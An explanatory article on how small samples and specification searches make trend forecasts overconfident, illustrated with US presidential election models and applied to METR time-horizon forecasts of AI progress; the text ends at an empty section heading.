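# Small-sample overfitting in trend-based forecasts of AI progress

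## How a trend forecast works and how it overfits

A trend forecast predicts future values by fitting a curve to past ones and extending it. Demographers forecast populations this way, economists forecast prices, and AI researchers forecast how capable models will become and how much computing power will go into them. The method requires little theory, because the forecaster does not need to know why a quantity has grown steadily, only to assume that it will continue to. But when there are only a handful of past observations, a curve can match them closely for reasons unrelated to what happens next. Statisticians call this overfitting. The curve matches accidental features of the past data, so it fits that data well but has large errors on new cases.

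US presidential elections are a standard cautionary example because there have been so few of them. Political scientists have used fewer than twenty past elections to build many fundamentals models, which predict results from the economy, incumbency and similar conditions instead of vote-intention polls. Some matched those elections closely but then missed new ones by more than their stated errors. Many forecasts of AI progress rest on records about as short, so they may have the same problem.

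### Two lines through short records

The political scientist Douglas Hibbs proposed a "bread and peace" model, in which income growth and war deaths decide whether the party in the White House keeps it. *Linear Models*, a chapter of online statistics notes, uses the income half of it as a teaching example, with data from 1952 to 2012. That makes 16 elections. The method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared misses, and it gives:

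vote share of the incumbent's party = 46.25 + 3.06 × income growth

Growth of 2% therefore implies 52.4% of the vote. The line has an R² of 0.58, so it accounts for 58% of the variation in the results around their average. R² measures in-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data used to build it. Forecasters care more about out-of-sample error, which is how far a model misses on data not used to build it. With 16 observations and two fitted parameters, an intercept and a slope, the line has 14 degrees of freedom (observations minus fitted parameters). The parameter count leaves out the weights used to average growth over the presidential term.

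Even without overfitting, 16 data points leave a lot of uncertainty. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the slope. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points of vote share per percentage point of growth. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, so it must also cover new noise. For one election in a year of average growth, it extends about 8 percentage points either side of the line, which includes both a heavy defeat and a landslide.

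The AI counterpart comes from Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI models. Its researchers introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026 AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's original graph ran over six years of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on a logarithmic scale the points lay near a straight line:

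log₂(time horizon) = a + b × date

Each increase of one on the left side of the equation is a doubling, so 1/b is the doubling time, the time a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. The 2025 paper estimated it at about seven months.

To extend the line, a forecaster counts doublings. A working month is about 167 hours, some 35 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, or 5.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models reach month-long tasks about 36 months after Opus 4.5, and if it doubles every four months, they do so after about 20. The doubling time is hard to treat as settled, since METR has also reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. People do take such dates seriously. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark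 currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Forecasters extend lines through other AI quantities as well, usually restricted to frontier models, those among the most capable at their release:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. It measures an input. To get from there to ability a forecaster needs something like a scaling law, a fitted equation linking a model's error to its compute, size or training data.
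- A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right. It cannot pass 100%, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out a further obstacle to long forecasts: nobody has yet built the benchmarks that would challenge the models of several years from now.
- A capability index is a single score that places models on one scale by combining many benchmarks, so that the record can continue after any one of them fills up.

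Time horizons get around the ceiling in a different way, by using human working time as the scale.

### What a regression does with noise

Suppose a forecaster tries to explain the 16 election results with four columns of random numbers. The columns have no connection to voting, but R² will not come out at zero. Least squares is free to choose whatever weights line the random numbers up with the results, and some accidental alignment always exists. With k pure-noise predictors, an intercept and n cases, the expected R² is

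k / (n − 1)

After a regression fits the intercept, n data points can still vary in n − 1 independent directions. Each useless predictor accounts for one of these on average, or 1/(n − 1) of the remaining variation. Four useless predictors fitted to 16 elections therefore have an expected R² of 4/15, or about 0.27.

And that is only the average. With normally distributed noise, about one set of four random columns in twenty pushes R² above 0.55, which is nearly what income growth achieves in the Hibbs example. (Income growth does it alone, though. A single random column gets past 0.25 only one time in twenty, so if nobody had searched for the variable, 0.58 would be good evidence that growth has something to do with votes.)

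New cases expose the cost. Write σ² for the noise variance: the average squared miss that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. When the predictors are random and normally distributed, the average squared error on the cases used for fitting is

σ² (n − k − 1) / n

and on new cases it is

σ² (1 + 1/n) (n − 2) / (n − k − 2)

With four predictors and 16 elections these come to 0.69σ² and 1.49σ². In squared terms the misses on past elections are less than half as large as the misses to come. The gap widens quickly as predictors accumulate:

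| Predictors, with 16 cases | Expected R² from pure noise | Squared error on past cases | Squared error on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.88σ² | 1.14σ² |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.69σ² | 1.49σ² |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.44σ² | 2.48σ² |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.19σ² | 7.44σ² |

With 100 cases and four predictors the two errors would be 0.95σ² and 1.05σ², close enough that few people would care.

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) splits this gap into parts. Fitting p coefficients lowers the average squared error on the n fitted cases by σ²p/n, because the coefficients partly fit the noise in those cases. This raises the error by the same amount on fresh outcomes at the same predictor values, where the noise is different. With five coefficients (four slopes and an intercept) and 16 cases, the errors are therefore 0.69σ² and 1.31σ². The error rises further, to 1.49σ²,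 because a new election also brings new economic conditions, and a slightly wrong slope adds more error at values the old data did not cover well. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares, moving to new predictor values never reduces the expected error.

These formulas rest on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that new cases come from the same range of conditions as the old ones, but a trend forecast is always for a date outside the range of past dates. The second is that there is no regime change, meaning a change in the process that produces the data, after which the old relationship no longer holds.

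An observed R² can be marked down in the same spirit. Walker (2007), in *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, compares several formulas for the R² to expect on new cases, among them one by Stein and Darlington:

1 − [(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)] × [(n − 2)/(n − k − 2)] × [(n + 1)/n] × (1 − R²)

For a four-predictor equation with an R² of 0.58 on 16 elections, this gives about 0.15. For Hibbs's single predictor, with the same R², it gives 0.49. Walker ranks this formula poorly, but he judges formulas by how close their estimates stay to the original R², which favors whichever formula lowers it least. A better test compares the estimates with the equation's actual performance on a whole population. Kennedy ran that test by simulation in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, using equations whose predictors a program had selected for fit, and the Stein formula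 did best in 12 of 18 experiments.

### Searching makes it much worse

All the arithmetic so far applies to a forecaster who chose the predictors before seeing how well they fit. In practice, people try many variables, dates or curves and keep the one that fits best. This is called a specification search, and it can produce a model that passes every routine check even though it fits only noise.

The statistician David Freedman published the classic demonstration in 1983. He generated 100 cases with 50 predictors, all random numbers, and fitted a regression with every predictor. He then kept only the predictors with a p-value under 0.25 (the p-value is the probability of an association at least that strong if the predictor has no effect) and fitted a second regression with those on the same data. Freedman repeated this ten times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000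 times. The full regressions looked like noise. Their average R² was 0.50, the value expected by chance with 50 predictors, 100 cases and no intercept, and the average p-value for the regression as a whole was also 0.50. After the screening, R² fell to 0.31 because there were fewer predictors, but the average p-value dropped to 0.011, which would look like a solid finding to anyone who saw only the second regression.

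Overfitting also makes the stated uncertainty unreliable. In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) used a standard stepwise procedure to select from 20 noise predictors in samples of 40 cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the coefficients it kept contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. With a stricter entry threshold of 0.05, none would contain it, because the procedure would keep a coefficient only if its interval excluded zero. Selection can also exaggerate real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues included one weak predictor with a true coefficient of 0.05, the stepwise estimates averaged 0.168, because the procedure kept that predictor mostly in samples where chance had inflated its effect.

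Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, gave an election example of overfitting in Mind Matters' *Election Models*. He fitted the popular vote in the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016 to the election-day high temperatures in nine small cities, chosen because he liked their names. The fit had to be perfect because, with nine predictors and ten elections, k/(n − 1) is 9/9. When applied to 1940, the same equation gave Franklin Roosevelt minus 11% of the vote, but he received 55%.

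Smith then cut the model to five variables and had software search every possible set. High and low temperatures for 25 cities gave him 50 variables, which make 2,118,760 sets of five. One set, using temperatures from Burlington, Cody, Dover, Elkins and Pocatello, produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.94 with the 1980–2016 election results (an R² of 0.88), but it failed badly on the elections from 1940 to 1976. With ten elections, roughly one in twenty sets of five noise variables fits as well as that one did, so a search through two million sets should find about 100,000 of them.

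A sensible theory rules out predictors such as the weather in Pocatello, but it narrows the choices less than one might hope. Armarium Interreta's *How to Create Your Own Highly-Accurate Election Forecasting Model*, a satire about Australian elections, starts from the reasonable idea that a good economy helps the government, but there are dozens of ways to measure the economy. It drops the awkward 1977 election, ignores changes in unemployment whenever the rate is below 4%, and uses a loop to test every pair of indicators. Each step raises R² and is given a plausible excuse.

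### Why the usual corrections do not catch it

Most software prints adjusted R², which corrects R² for the number of predictors. It equals 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1), and its expected value for pure noise is zero. But k counts only the predictors in the final equation, not those the analyst tried and dropped. When OSE data science ran Freedman's experiment, screening raised adjusted R² from 0.08 to 0.26, although every predictor was still random. Analysts also use adjusted R² to choose predictors, which freerangestats.info (2024) counts as a form of stepwise regression, with worse problems in smaller samples.

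Adjusted R² has a second limitation, even without a search. It estimates how well the true equation would fit, but the forecaster has only an estimated one. With four predictors, 16 elections and an R² of 0.58, adjusted R² is 0.43, while the Stein formula gives 0.15. In Kennedy's simulations, Wherry's formula, which is of the same type as adjusted R², gave the most biased estimate of fit to new cases in almost every experiment.

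Leave-one-out testing comes closer to measuring how well the equation predicts a new election. The analyst removes one election, fits the equation to the other 15, predicts the missing result, and repeats this for every election. Rosset and Tibshirani give a shortcut for least squares, which is to divide each ordinary miss by 1 − h. Here h is the case's leverage, a measure of how strongly its predictor values let it pull the line towards itself. Leverage averages 5/16 with four predictors and an intercept, so the misses grow by a factor of about 1.45 and the squared error rises from 0.69σ² to about 1.45σ², close to the correct value of 1.49σ².

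Testing a model by leaving out one case at a time is valid only if the predictors were fixed in advance. If an analyst used all 16 elections to choose the variables, each left-out election has already influenced the choice. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1997) call this selection bias in *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting*, and avoided it in their own simulations by choosing predictors without looking at the sample. An analyst can also repeat the entire search for variables each time a case is left out, but this requires a record of how the search was done.

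No formula can correct for the number of specifications an analyst tried without a record of them. The final equation and the data are the same whether the analyst tried one specification or two million, so any statistic computed from them alone is also the same.

Mielke and colleagues warn that leave-one-out can be too optimistic when neighbouring cases resemble each other, because the missing value can be predicted from its neighbours. This plausibly applies to a time series of AI models, since successive models from one developer often share methods and data. In a hindcast, the analyst hides later data, forecasts it from earlier data and scores the result. This is closer to what a forecaster has to do, but it too becomes weak evidence if the analyst tries several methods and reports the one that scored best.

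### Where the danger lies for an AI trend

An AI trend line usually has one predictor, the date. For 16 models and one predictor, the formulas above give squared errors of 0.88σ² on past cases and 1.14σ² on new ones, which is a mild penalty. The comparison with overloaded election models therefore looks unfair to AI forecasters if we consider only the number of predictors.

A high R² is weak evidence that a trend forecast is right. R² measures how much better a curve fits the data than a flat line at their average, and when a quantity has doubled several times, almost any rising curve fits much better than that line. An exponential curve and a superexponential one (whose doubling time gets shorter) can both have an R² above 0.9 on the same points but imply very different dates.

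The larger risk comes from choices the analyst makes but does not report. The analyst has to decide when the series begins, which models count as frontier models, which tasks to include, what success rate to require and what curve to fit. Four start dates, three definitions of a frontier model, two task sets, two success rates and two curves make 96 possible forecasts, and each would appear in print as a simple curve with two or three parameters.

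Unlike Smith's search through the weather, a search through those 96 lines cannot create a trend where none exists, because time horizons really have grown and most of the lines would show that. But the search can change the trend's slope and curvature. In the month-long-task example, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings the date forward by about 15 months.

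## The record of economy-based election models

Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, published an equation for presidential votes in 1978 and has used versions of it to forecast most elections since 1980. Political scientists soon built competing models. There are now enough forecasts to compare how well these models fit past elections with how well they predicted later ones.

Few presidential elections are available for fitting a model, and data requirements reduce the number further. The Christian Science Monitor's *The problem with predicting presidential elections* counts 57 presidential elections up to 2012, of which 48 have reliable popular-vote totals. Gallup began its presidential election polls in 1936, so a model that needs polls can be fitted to 20 elections, or 17 if it also needs economic data from 1948 onwards.

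### Three equations

The three best-known models forecast the two-party vote, which is a candidate's share of the votes for the Democrat and the Republican, leaving everyone else out. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives the current version of Fair's model:

V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673 G + 0.792 Z − 0.721 P) + 3.25 WAR + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR

V is the Democratic share, in percent. The economic inputs are G, growth in output per person over the first three quarters of the election year; P, inflation over the 15 quarters before the election; and Z, the number of those 15 quarters with annualized growth above 3.2%. The variable I equals 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, so that a good economy helps the party in office. DPER marks a sitting president who is running again, DUR marks a party that has held office for a long time, and WAR marks the elections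 of 1920, 1944 and 1948.

Hibbs's "bread and peace" model has fewer parts. The previous section used only its income half. Hibbs (2007), in *The Economy, the War in Iraq and the 2004 Presidential Election*, gives the whole equation:

vote share of the president's party = 46.2 + 3.61 × income growth − 0.307 × war deaths in thousands

Income growth is a weighted average over the presidential term. Each quarter counts 0.914 times as much as the one after it, so growth a year ago gets about 70% of the weight of current growth. Hibbs estimated the 0.914 from the same elections, which makes it a fourth fitted parameter.

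The war term depends almost entirely on two elections. About 29,000 Americans had died in Korea by the 1952 election and about the same number in Vietnam by 1968, and in both years the term lowers the forecast by about 9 points. In every other year its effect is zero or tiny, partly because the model exempts a president who inherits a war from the penalty for a full term, which covers 1956 and 1972. Hibbs used regressions to choose that rule. There may well be good political reasons for it, but two elections are too few to test it. Hibbs did try 22 variations in functional form in *Bread and Peace Voting in U.S. Presidential Elections* (2000) and found that none improved the model.

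Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University, adds public opinion of the president. After the 2004 election he re-estimated his "Time for Change" model, and *TFC is the Time-for-Change Dummy Variable* (2004) reproduces the result:

V = 50.3 + 0.81 GDP + 0.113 NETAPP − 4.7 TFC

Here V is the vote share of the president's party, GDP is economic growth in the first half of the election year, and NETAPP is the president's approval minus disapproval in Gallup's final June poll. TFC equals 1 if the party has held the White House for two or more terms and 0 if it has been there for one. Hibbs objects to variables like approval because the economy and wars shape them, so a model that includes them explains less about why people vote as they do. That objection is fair if the model is meant to explain votes, but a forecaster only needs the variable to be informative and available in time.

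All three fitted past elections closely:

| Model | Elections | Fitted coefficients | In-sample fit | Stated standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair, 1992 update | 20 (1916–1992) | 8 | R² 0.96 | 1.9 points |
| Hibbs, 2007 | 14 (1952–2004) | 4 | adjusted R² 0.83 | 2.4 points |
| Abramowitz, 2004 forecast | 14 (1948–2000) | 4 | R² just over 0.90 | 2.0 points |

The standard error is roughly the typical size of a miss. Abramowitz's figures come from his forecast page at Emory University (2004).

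### Fair's miss in 1992

The clearest failure came from an earlier version of Fair's equation than the one in the table. Fair had fitted that version to the 19 elections from 1916 to 1988, and in *The Effect of Economic Events on Votes for President* (1996) he applied it to the 1992 race. It predicted that Bill Clinton would get 43.7% of the two-party vote, but he got 53.5%. Fair had used the actual growth and inflation figures for 1992, so the error did not come from a bad economic forecast.

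The miss of 9.8 points was 3.3 times the equation's standard error of 2.96. A forecast for a new election should also allow for uncertainty in the six fitted coefficients, which raises the standard error to about 3.4 points if conditions are typical. Even with that larger standard error, a miss this large should happen only about once in 80 elections.

Fair looked for what the equation had left out. He noticed that none of the 15 quarters before the election had really strong growth, so he added a count of "good news" quarters. For the growth needed to count, he tried thresholds from 2.0% to 4.0% in steps of 0.1 and kept 2.9%, which fitted best. He also tried five versions of the penalty for long incumbency, three windows for growth and two for inflation. Those options alone allow 21 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 630 equations. He tested and rejected unemployment, the size of the armed forces and ten weighted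 averages of growth like the one in Hibbs's model.

This was a specification search, and it made the model even more overconfident. When Fair fitted the new equation to the elections up to 1988, it missed 1992, the election that had prompted the search, by 6.8 points instead of 9.8. But the equation's standard error fell to 1.38 points, so the miss grew from 3.3 standard errors to 4.9. The Stein and Darlington formula, which does not account for discarded versions, would still give an R² of about 0.89 for the 20-election equation on new cases.

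Fair also ran a hindcast, fitting the eight coefficients to only the 12 elections up to 1960 and forecasting the rest. The forecasts for 1964 to 1988 missed by an average of 1.4 points, which he called remarkable, but the 1992 forecast missed by 7.2. The accuracy through 1988 is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had chosen the variables knowing the results of all those elections.

Other free choices mattered too. When Fair re-estimated the old equation on revised data for the same elections, the effect of one point of growth fell from 1.04 points of vote share to 0.42. Fair's measure of the 1992 result also depended on an assumption, that the independent candidate Ross Perot took votes about equally from both parties. He notes that the large miss would vanish if all of Perot's votes had come from George H. W. Bush.

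Fair warned that data mining might be a serious problem and listed changes that had "helped the fit", such as treating the war years separately. He wrote that there might be something to the equation if it came within 2 or 3 points of the result in the next two or three elections, and that otherwise he would have to keep searching.

Such a test counts only for elections after the equation stopped changing. In *Vote Equations*, written after the 2024 election, Fair says that he made a few changes before the 1992 election and none since, apart from re-estimating the coefficients. But his 1996 article presents those changes as a response to the 1992 election, and Hibbs reports another change in the update after 1996, when Fair raised the good-news threshold from 2.9% to 3.2% following revisions to the national accounts. The record that counts therefore starts in 2000. It includes a bad miss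 in 2004, which Hibbs likens to an error of 11 or 12 points in the margin between the candidates, or about 6 points of vote share.

### Every model favored Gore in 2000

In 2000 the economy was strong, the president was fairly popular, and the published academic models agreed that Vice President Al Gore would win comfortably. Gore won 50.3% of the two-party vote and lost the Electoral College. Los Angeles Times' *Flaw in the Anointment* (2001) reported the forecasts of several of the modellers:

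| Forecaster | Forecast for Gore | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas Holbrook | 60.3% | 10.0 points |
| Michael Lewis-Beck and Charles Tien | 56.9% | 6.6 points |
| Alan Abramowitz | 53.2% | 2.9 points |
| James Campbell | 52.8% | 2.5 points |

The newspaper covered seven forecasts, which ranged from 52.8% to 60.3%, and all were too high. The same models had come close to most of the results when applied to elections back to 1948. Hibbs's equation was later also too high, giving Gore 54.8% even with 2000 among the elections he used to fit it.

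The forecasters disagreed about what had gone wrong. Holbrook thought voters had given the economy less weight than usual. Campbell blamed Gore's campaign for failing to take credit for the economy, while Abramowitz pointed to fatigue with Clinton's scandals and to votes lost to Ralph Nader, the Green candidate. Lewis-Beck and Tien, who had thought in May that the election would not even be close, called the result a random shock. Any of these explanations could be right, but one election is too little evidence to choose between them, and a modeller who added a variable for one of them would be repeating what Fair did after 1992.

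The agreement before the election was also less reassuring than it looked, because the models used much the same elections and overlapping measures of the economy and of public opinion. Their errors were therefore likely to be correlated, in which case seven forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

Political scientists already had a way to deal with disagreement between models. In *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, Bartels (1997) argued that classical statistics handles specification searches badly. He recommended a Bayesian method that averages the results of many specifications, giving more weight to those the data support. In 2001 he and John Zaller applied averaging to presidential vote models in *Presidential Vote Models: A Recount*.

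Averaging changes the interval as well as the central forecast. If model m has weight w, forecast f and error variance s², the variance of the combined forecast is

Σ w [s² + (f − average f)²]

The first term is the uncertainty reported for each model, and the second comes from the disagreement between models, which a forecaster omits by reporting only one model. Suppose the four forecasts in the table get equal weight and each has a standard error of 2.5 points. The average forecast is then 55.8%, with a combined standard error of 3.9 points. Gore's result is 1.4 standard errors below that forecast, compared with 2.2 using a single model's standard error of 2.5 points. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share, and the average forecast is still 5.5 points too high.

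### Silver's audit

In March 2012 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, checked the record of economy-based election models. According to Angry Bear's *Silver vs Academic Election Forecasters*, he defined a population of published forecasts and tried to find every one in it, which kept him from picking out memorable failures. The forecasts covered the five elections from 1992 to 2008. All the models had fitted their past data extremely well, and some reportedly explained as much as 90% of the variation in the vote.

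Silver wrote that models using only fundamentals had "almost no predictive power at all" on new elections. When he regressed the results on their forecasts, R² was 0.037, a correlation of about 0.19.

Silver's figure comes from many forecasts of only five elections, and forecasts for the same election tend to err together. If we count each election once, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.19 runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, so his figure is compatible with both useless models and very good ones.

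R² is also a harsh measure for those five elections because their results were so similar. The president's party got between 46% and 55% each time, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. From 1952 to 1988, a period with several landslides, the standard deviation was 6.5. A model that typically missed by 2.5 points in both periods would have an R² of about 0.85 in the earlier one and 0.50 in the later one. (Silver guessed that a well-built fundamentals model could explain about half of the variation.) The fall from 0.9 to 0.04 is much larger than this effect, so part of it must be due to overfitting, some other real failure, or very bad luck.

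Political scientists replied within days. John Sides, in Good Authority's *How I Think About Presidential Elections Forecasts* (2012), accepted several of Silver's criticisms but said that the models rarely pick the wrong winner, so they would not badly mislead an ordinary reader. They had been right about 85% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple rule that ignores the economy would also have done well. Abramowitz's figures for 1948 to 2012 show that the president's party won the popular vote in seven of eight elections after one term in office, and in three of nine after two or more. Always picking the president's party after one term and its opponent after two or more would have been right 13 times out of 17, or 76%. That rule also benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that the models should be compared with a baseline well above 50%.

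Another political scientist, Jonathan Bernstein, argued in *Fun With Forecast Models* (2012) that the three strongest models in Silver's collection had done quite well, and he thought there was a good case that singling them out was not cherry-picking. That case could hold if the models stood out for their design before the results came in. Choosing them by their results would be another specification search, this time among finished models, and some of a few dozen forecasters will do well over five elections by luck.

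Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argued that fundamentals help predict elections, but less than most forecasters claim. This explanation fits both sides' evidence. The published intervals generally left out uncertainty about the coefficients, the choice of specification, and how popular votes turn into Electoral College votes. Lauderdale and Linzer included all three in a Bayesian model of state results from 1952 to 2012. They found that, for predictors of ordinary strength, a 95% prediction interval should extend about 7 points either side of the national forecast and about 10 points either side of a state forecast.

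A standard error of 2 points, as in Abramowitz's 2004 forecast, implies an interval of about 4 points either side. The wider interval, 7 points either side, is much less useful because, centred on 52%, it runs from 45% to 59%, a range that includes 9 of the 14 election results from 1952 to 2004. A forecaster who is honest about the uncertainty in fundamentals can often rule out little more than a landslide for one side.

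### From 2016 to 2024

The next three elections were kinder to the models as a group. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, extended Silver's comparison by averaging all the fundamentals forecasts for each election and measuring how far that average missed:

| Election | Number of forecasts | Miss of the average forecast |
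| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 6 | 3.4 points |
| 1996 | 12 | 1.4 points |
| 2000 | 9 | 5.0 points |
| 2004 | 15 | 2.9 points |
| 2008 | 16 | 2.1 points |
| 2012 | 12 | 1.3 points |
| 2016 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 2020 | 10 | 0.1 points |

In 2016 and 2020, the average of the fundamentals models was closer to the result than the leading poll-based forecasts, even though those used surveys taken up to the day before the vote. Over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, the two approaches were about equally accurate, with errors of 1.0 and 0.9 points. The comparison somewhat favors the fundamentals models, because Grimmer and colleagues compared the average of ten or more of them with individual poll-based forecasts, and averaging cancels errors in opposite directions.

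In 2016, the models made many errors that could offset one another. The New American gives Fair's forecast as 54.1% for Donald Trump, who received 48.9%. Abramowitz (2016) forecast 51.4% for Trump. According to Angry Bear's *The 2016 election economy* (2016), the Bread and Peace model, which PollyVote ran that year without Hibbs, predicted that Hillary Clinton would win. She did win the popular vote.

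Abramowitz did not believe his own forecast. The model assumes that both parties nominate mainstream candidates who run equally competent campaigns, and he thought Trump broke both assumptions, so he called Clinton the strong favorite. She won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Based on the model, he had given the Republicans about a 66% chance, which for a forecast of 51.4% implies a standard error of about 3.4 points. That is well above the 2.0 he had stated in 2004 and almost exactly what Lauderdale and Linzer recommend.

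Silver had also softened his view of fundamentals, or at least changed his emphasis. Political Wire's *Nate Silver, Then and Now* (2017) sets his 2012 verdict beside his January 2017 complaint that reporters had ignored economic conditions pointing to a close race. The two remarks can be reconciled, because an indicator can be too weak to predict the vote within a few points and still be reason enough to doubt a confident prediction of a comfortable win.

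The pandemic made 2020 unlike any election in the data. Fair declined to make a forecast because, as Significance quotes him, his model "has nothing to say about the effects of pandemics". That was reasonable, but it means the equation's record omits the election it was most likely to get wrong. Enns, Colner and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election* that their model got every state right in 2020 except Georgia. It used state economies and presidential approval, with data more than 100 days old by election day. A forecast that repeated the 2016 map would have got five states wrong.

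Most models forecast a close election in 2024, and it was close. Fair's final forecast for Kamala Harris was 49.5%, and she received 49.3%. His first forecast, made two years earlier, before anyone knew who the candidates would be or how the economy would do, was 48.2%. His equation has a standard error of about 3 points and should come within 0.2 points only about one time in twenty, so although the final forecast was good, its precision was mostly luck. Abramowitz had Harris narrowly ahead in both the popular and the electoral vote (*Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election With Slight Edge*, Rasmussen Reports, 2024), but she lost both. Of the eight models in that year's main academic collection that forecast the Electoral College, five had Trump winning and three had Harris.

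The list below gives individual forecasts from the three models. It is incomplete, and two entries, Fair's for 1992 and Hibbs's for 2004, were calculated after the vote from coefficients fitted to earlier elections.

| Election | Model | Forecast for the president's party | Result | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Fair | 56.3% | 46.5% | +9.8 |
| 2000 | Abramowitz | 53.2% | 50.3% | +2.9 |
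| 2004 | Abramowitz | 53.7% | 51.2% | +2.5 |
| 2004 | Hibbs | 52.2% | 51.2% | +0.9 |
| 2008 | Abramowitz | 45.7% | 46.3% | −0.6 |
| 2008 | Hibbs | 48.2% | 46.3% | +1.9 |
| 2012 | Hibbs | 47.2% | 52.0% | −4.8 |
| 2016 | Abramowitz | 48.6% | 51.1% | −2.5 |
| 2016 | Fair | 45.9% | 51.1% | −5.2 |
| 2024 | Fair | 49.5% | 49.3% | +0.2 |

The root-mean-square error is 4.1 points for all ten forecasts and 2.9 without 1992, compared with the standard errors of 2 to 3 points that the modellers had stated. Abramowitz's reports show a similar increase in error. His model's average out-of-sample error was 1.7 points before 2004, according to his post-mortem at Emory University, and 2.2 points for the seven elections up to 2012. Hibbs's forecasts for 2008 and 2012 come from Hibbs (2008), *Implications of the 'Bread and Peace' Model*, and Reason's *"Bread and Peace" Model Predicts Obama Loss*.

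Supporters of this approach still defend its accuracy. In *Election forecasting*, Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues (2025) defend it with examples from four countries. They also ask readers to credit the approach for its long lead times, simplicity and transparency.

### How long it takes to tell good forecasters apart

Many forecasters now publish a probability of winning instead of a vote share. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many elections it would take to evaluate such forecasts, under assumptions that make the task as easy as possible. Their simplest case compares a forecaster who has a fixed chance p of naming the winner with a pundit who flips a coin, and assumes that elections are independent. They looked for the number of elections needed for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than the pundit.

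After T elections, a forecaster who calls each one correctly with probability p leads a coin-flipper by T(p − ½) correct calls on average, with a variance of T[p(1 − p) + ¼]. The average lead grows in proportion to T and the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root, so skill eventually shows. With p = 0.75, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, the average lead after 24 elections is 6 calls and the standard deviation is 3.2. The forecaster's chance of being ahead passes 95% only at that point, after 96 years.

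| Forecaster's chance of naming the winner | Elections needed | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Comparing two competent forecasters takes far longer. Suppose that a candidate's true chance of winning is 89% in every election, and that one forecaster always says 89% while the other says 85%. Grimmer and colleagues score them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). The better forecaster scores better only if the candidate wins more than 87% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. In a short run of elections, the share of wins can easily fall below 87% by chance. The better forecaster is 95% likely to be ahead only after 2,588 years.

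It seems as if state results should help, since each election produces about 50 of them. They help much less than that because forecasting errors in different states are correlated. If N states have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, one election provides about as much information as two independent results. Grimmer and colleagues also ran simulations that assumed FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was correct. Distinguishing that model from The Economist's by state-level Brier scores took 21 elections, or 84 years. It would take longer with real elections, because voters and polling change over that time.

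These results also apply to Silver's audit, whose five elections were too few to show whether fundamentals models have skill. But the long waits come from scoring only wins and losses. A vote share also shows how far off a forecast was, and if the forecaster states an expected error, a single election can show that the forecast failed badly, as happened with Fair's equation in 1992.

### Winner, margin and interval

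Critics who say that these models failed can mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A model may be said to have failed because it named the wrong winner. The public notices this, but it is a poor measure of accuracy, because even an excellent model will often name the loser in a run of close elections. Holbrook's forecast missed by 10 points in 2000 but still picked the popular-vote winner. Abramowitz's missed by 2.5 points in 2016 and picked the popular-vote loser, who became president. Fair says he would rather name the wrong winner in a close race with a small error than call a landslide correctly with a large one, even though the correct call would bring him better publicity.

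Critics may instead mean that the margin was wrong. The models' record on margins is mixed, with several large misses in 1992 and 2000 and a respectable average since 2008. Past results have ranged from about 45% to 62%, so a model that typically misses by 3 or 4 points can still contain real information about voters. But it is not much help in predicting the next election, because every recent result has fallen between 46% and 55%.

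The best-supported complaint is that the intervals were too narrow. If a model's 95% intervals are correct, three or more of ten results will fall outside them only about 1% of the time, so ten elections are enough to expose a badly overconfident forecaster. Fair's stated errors proved too small in a single election, and the search he ran afterwards made them smaller still. Lauderdale and Linzer's interval of 7 points either side would have covered the result for nine of the ten forecasts in the table of individual forecasts, and for all of the four listed for 2000 except Holbrook's.

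## The choices and measurement errors inside an AI trend line

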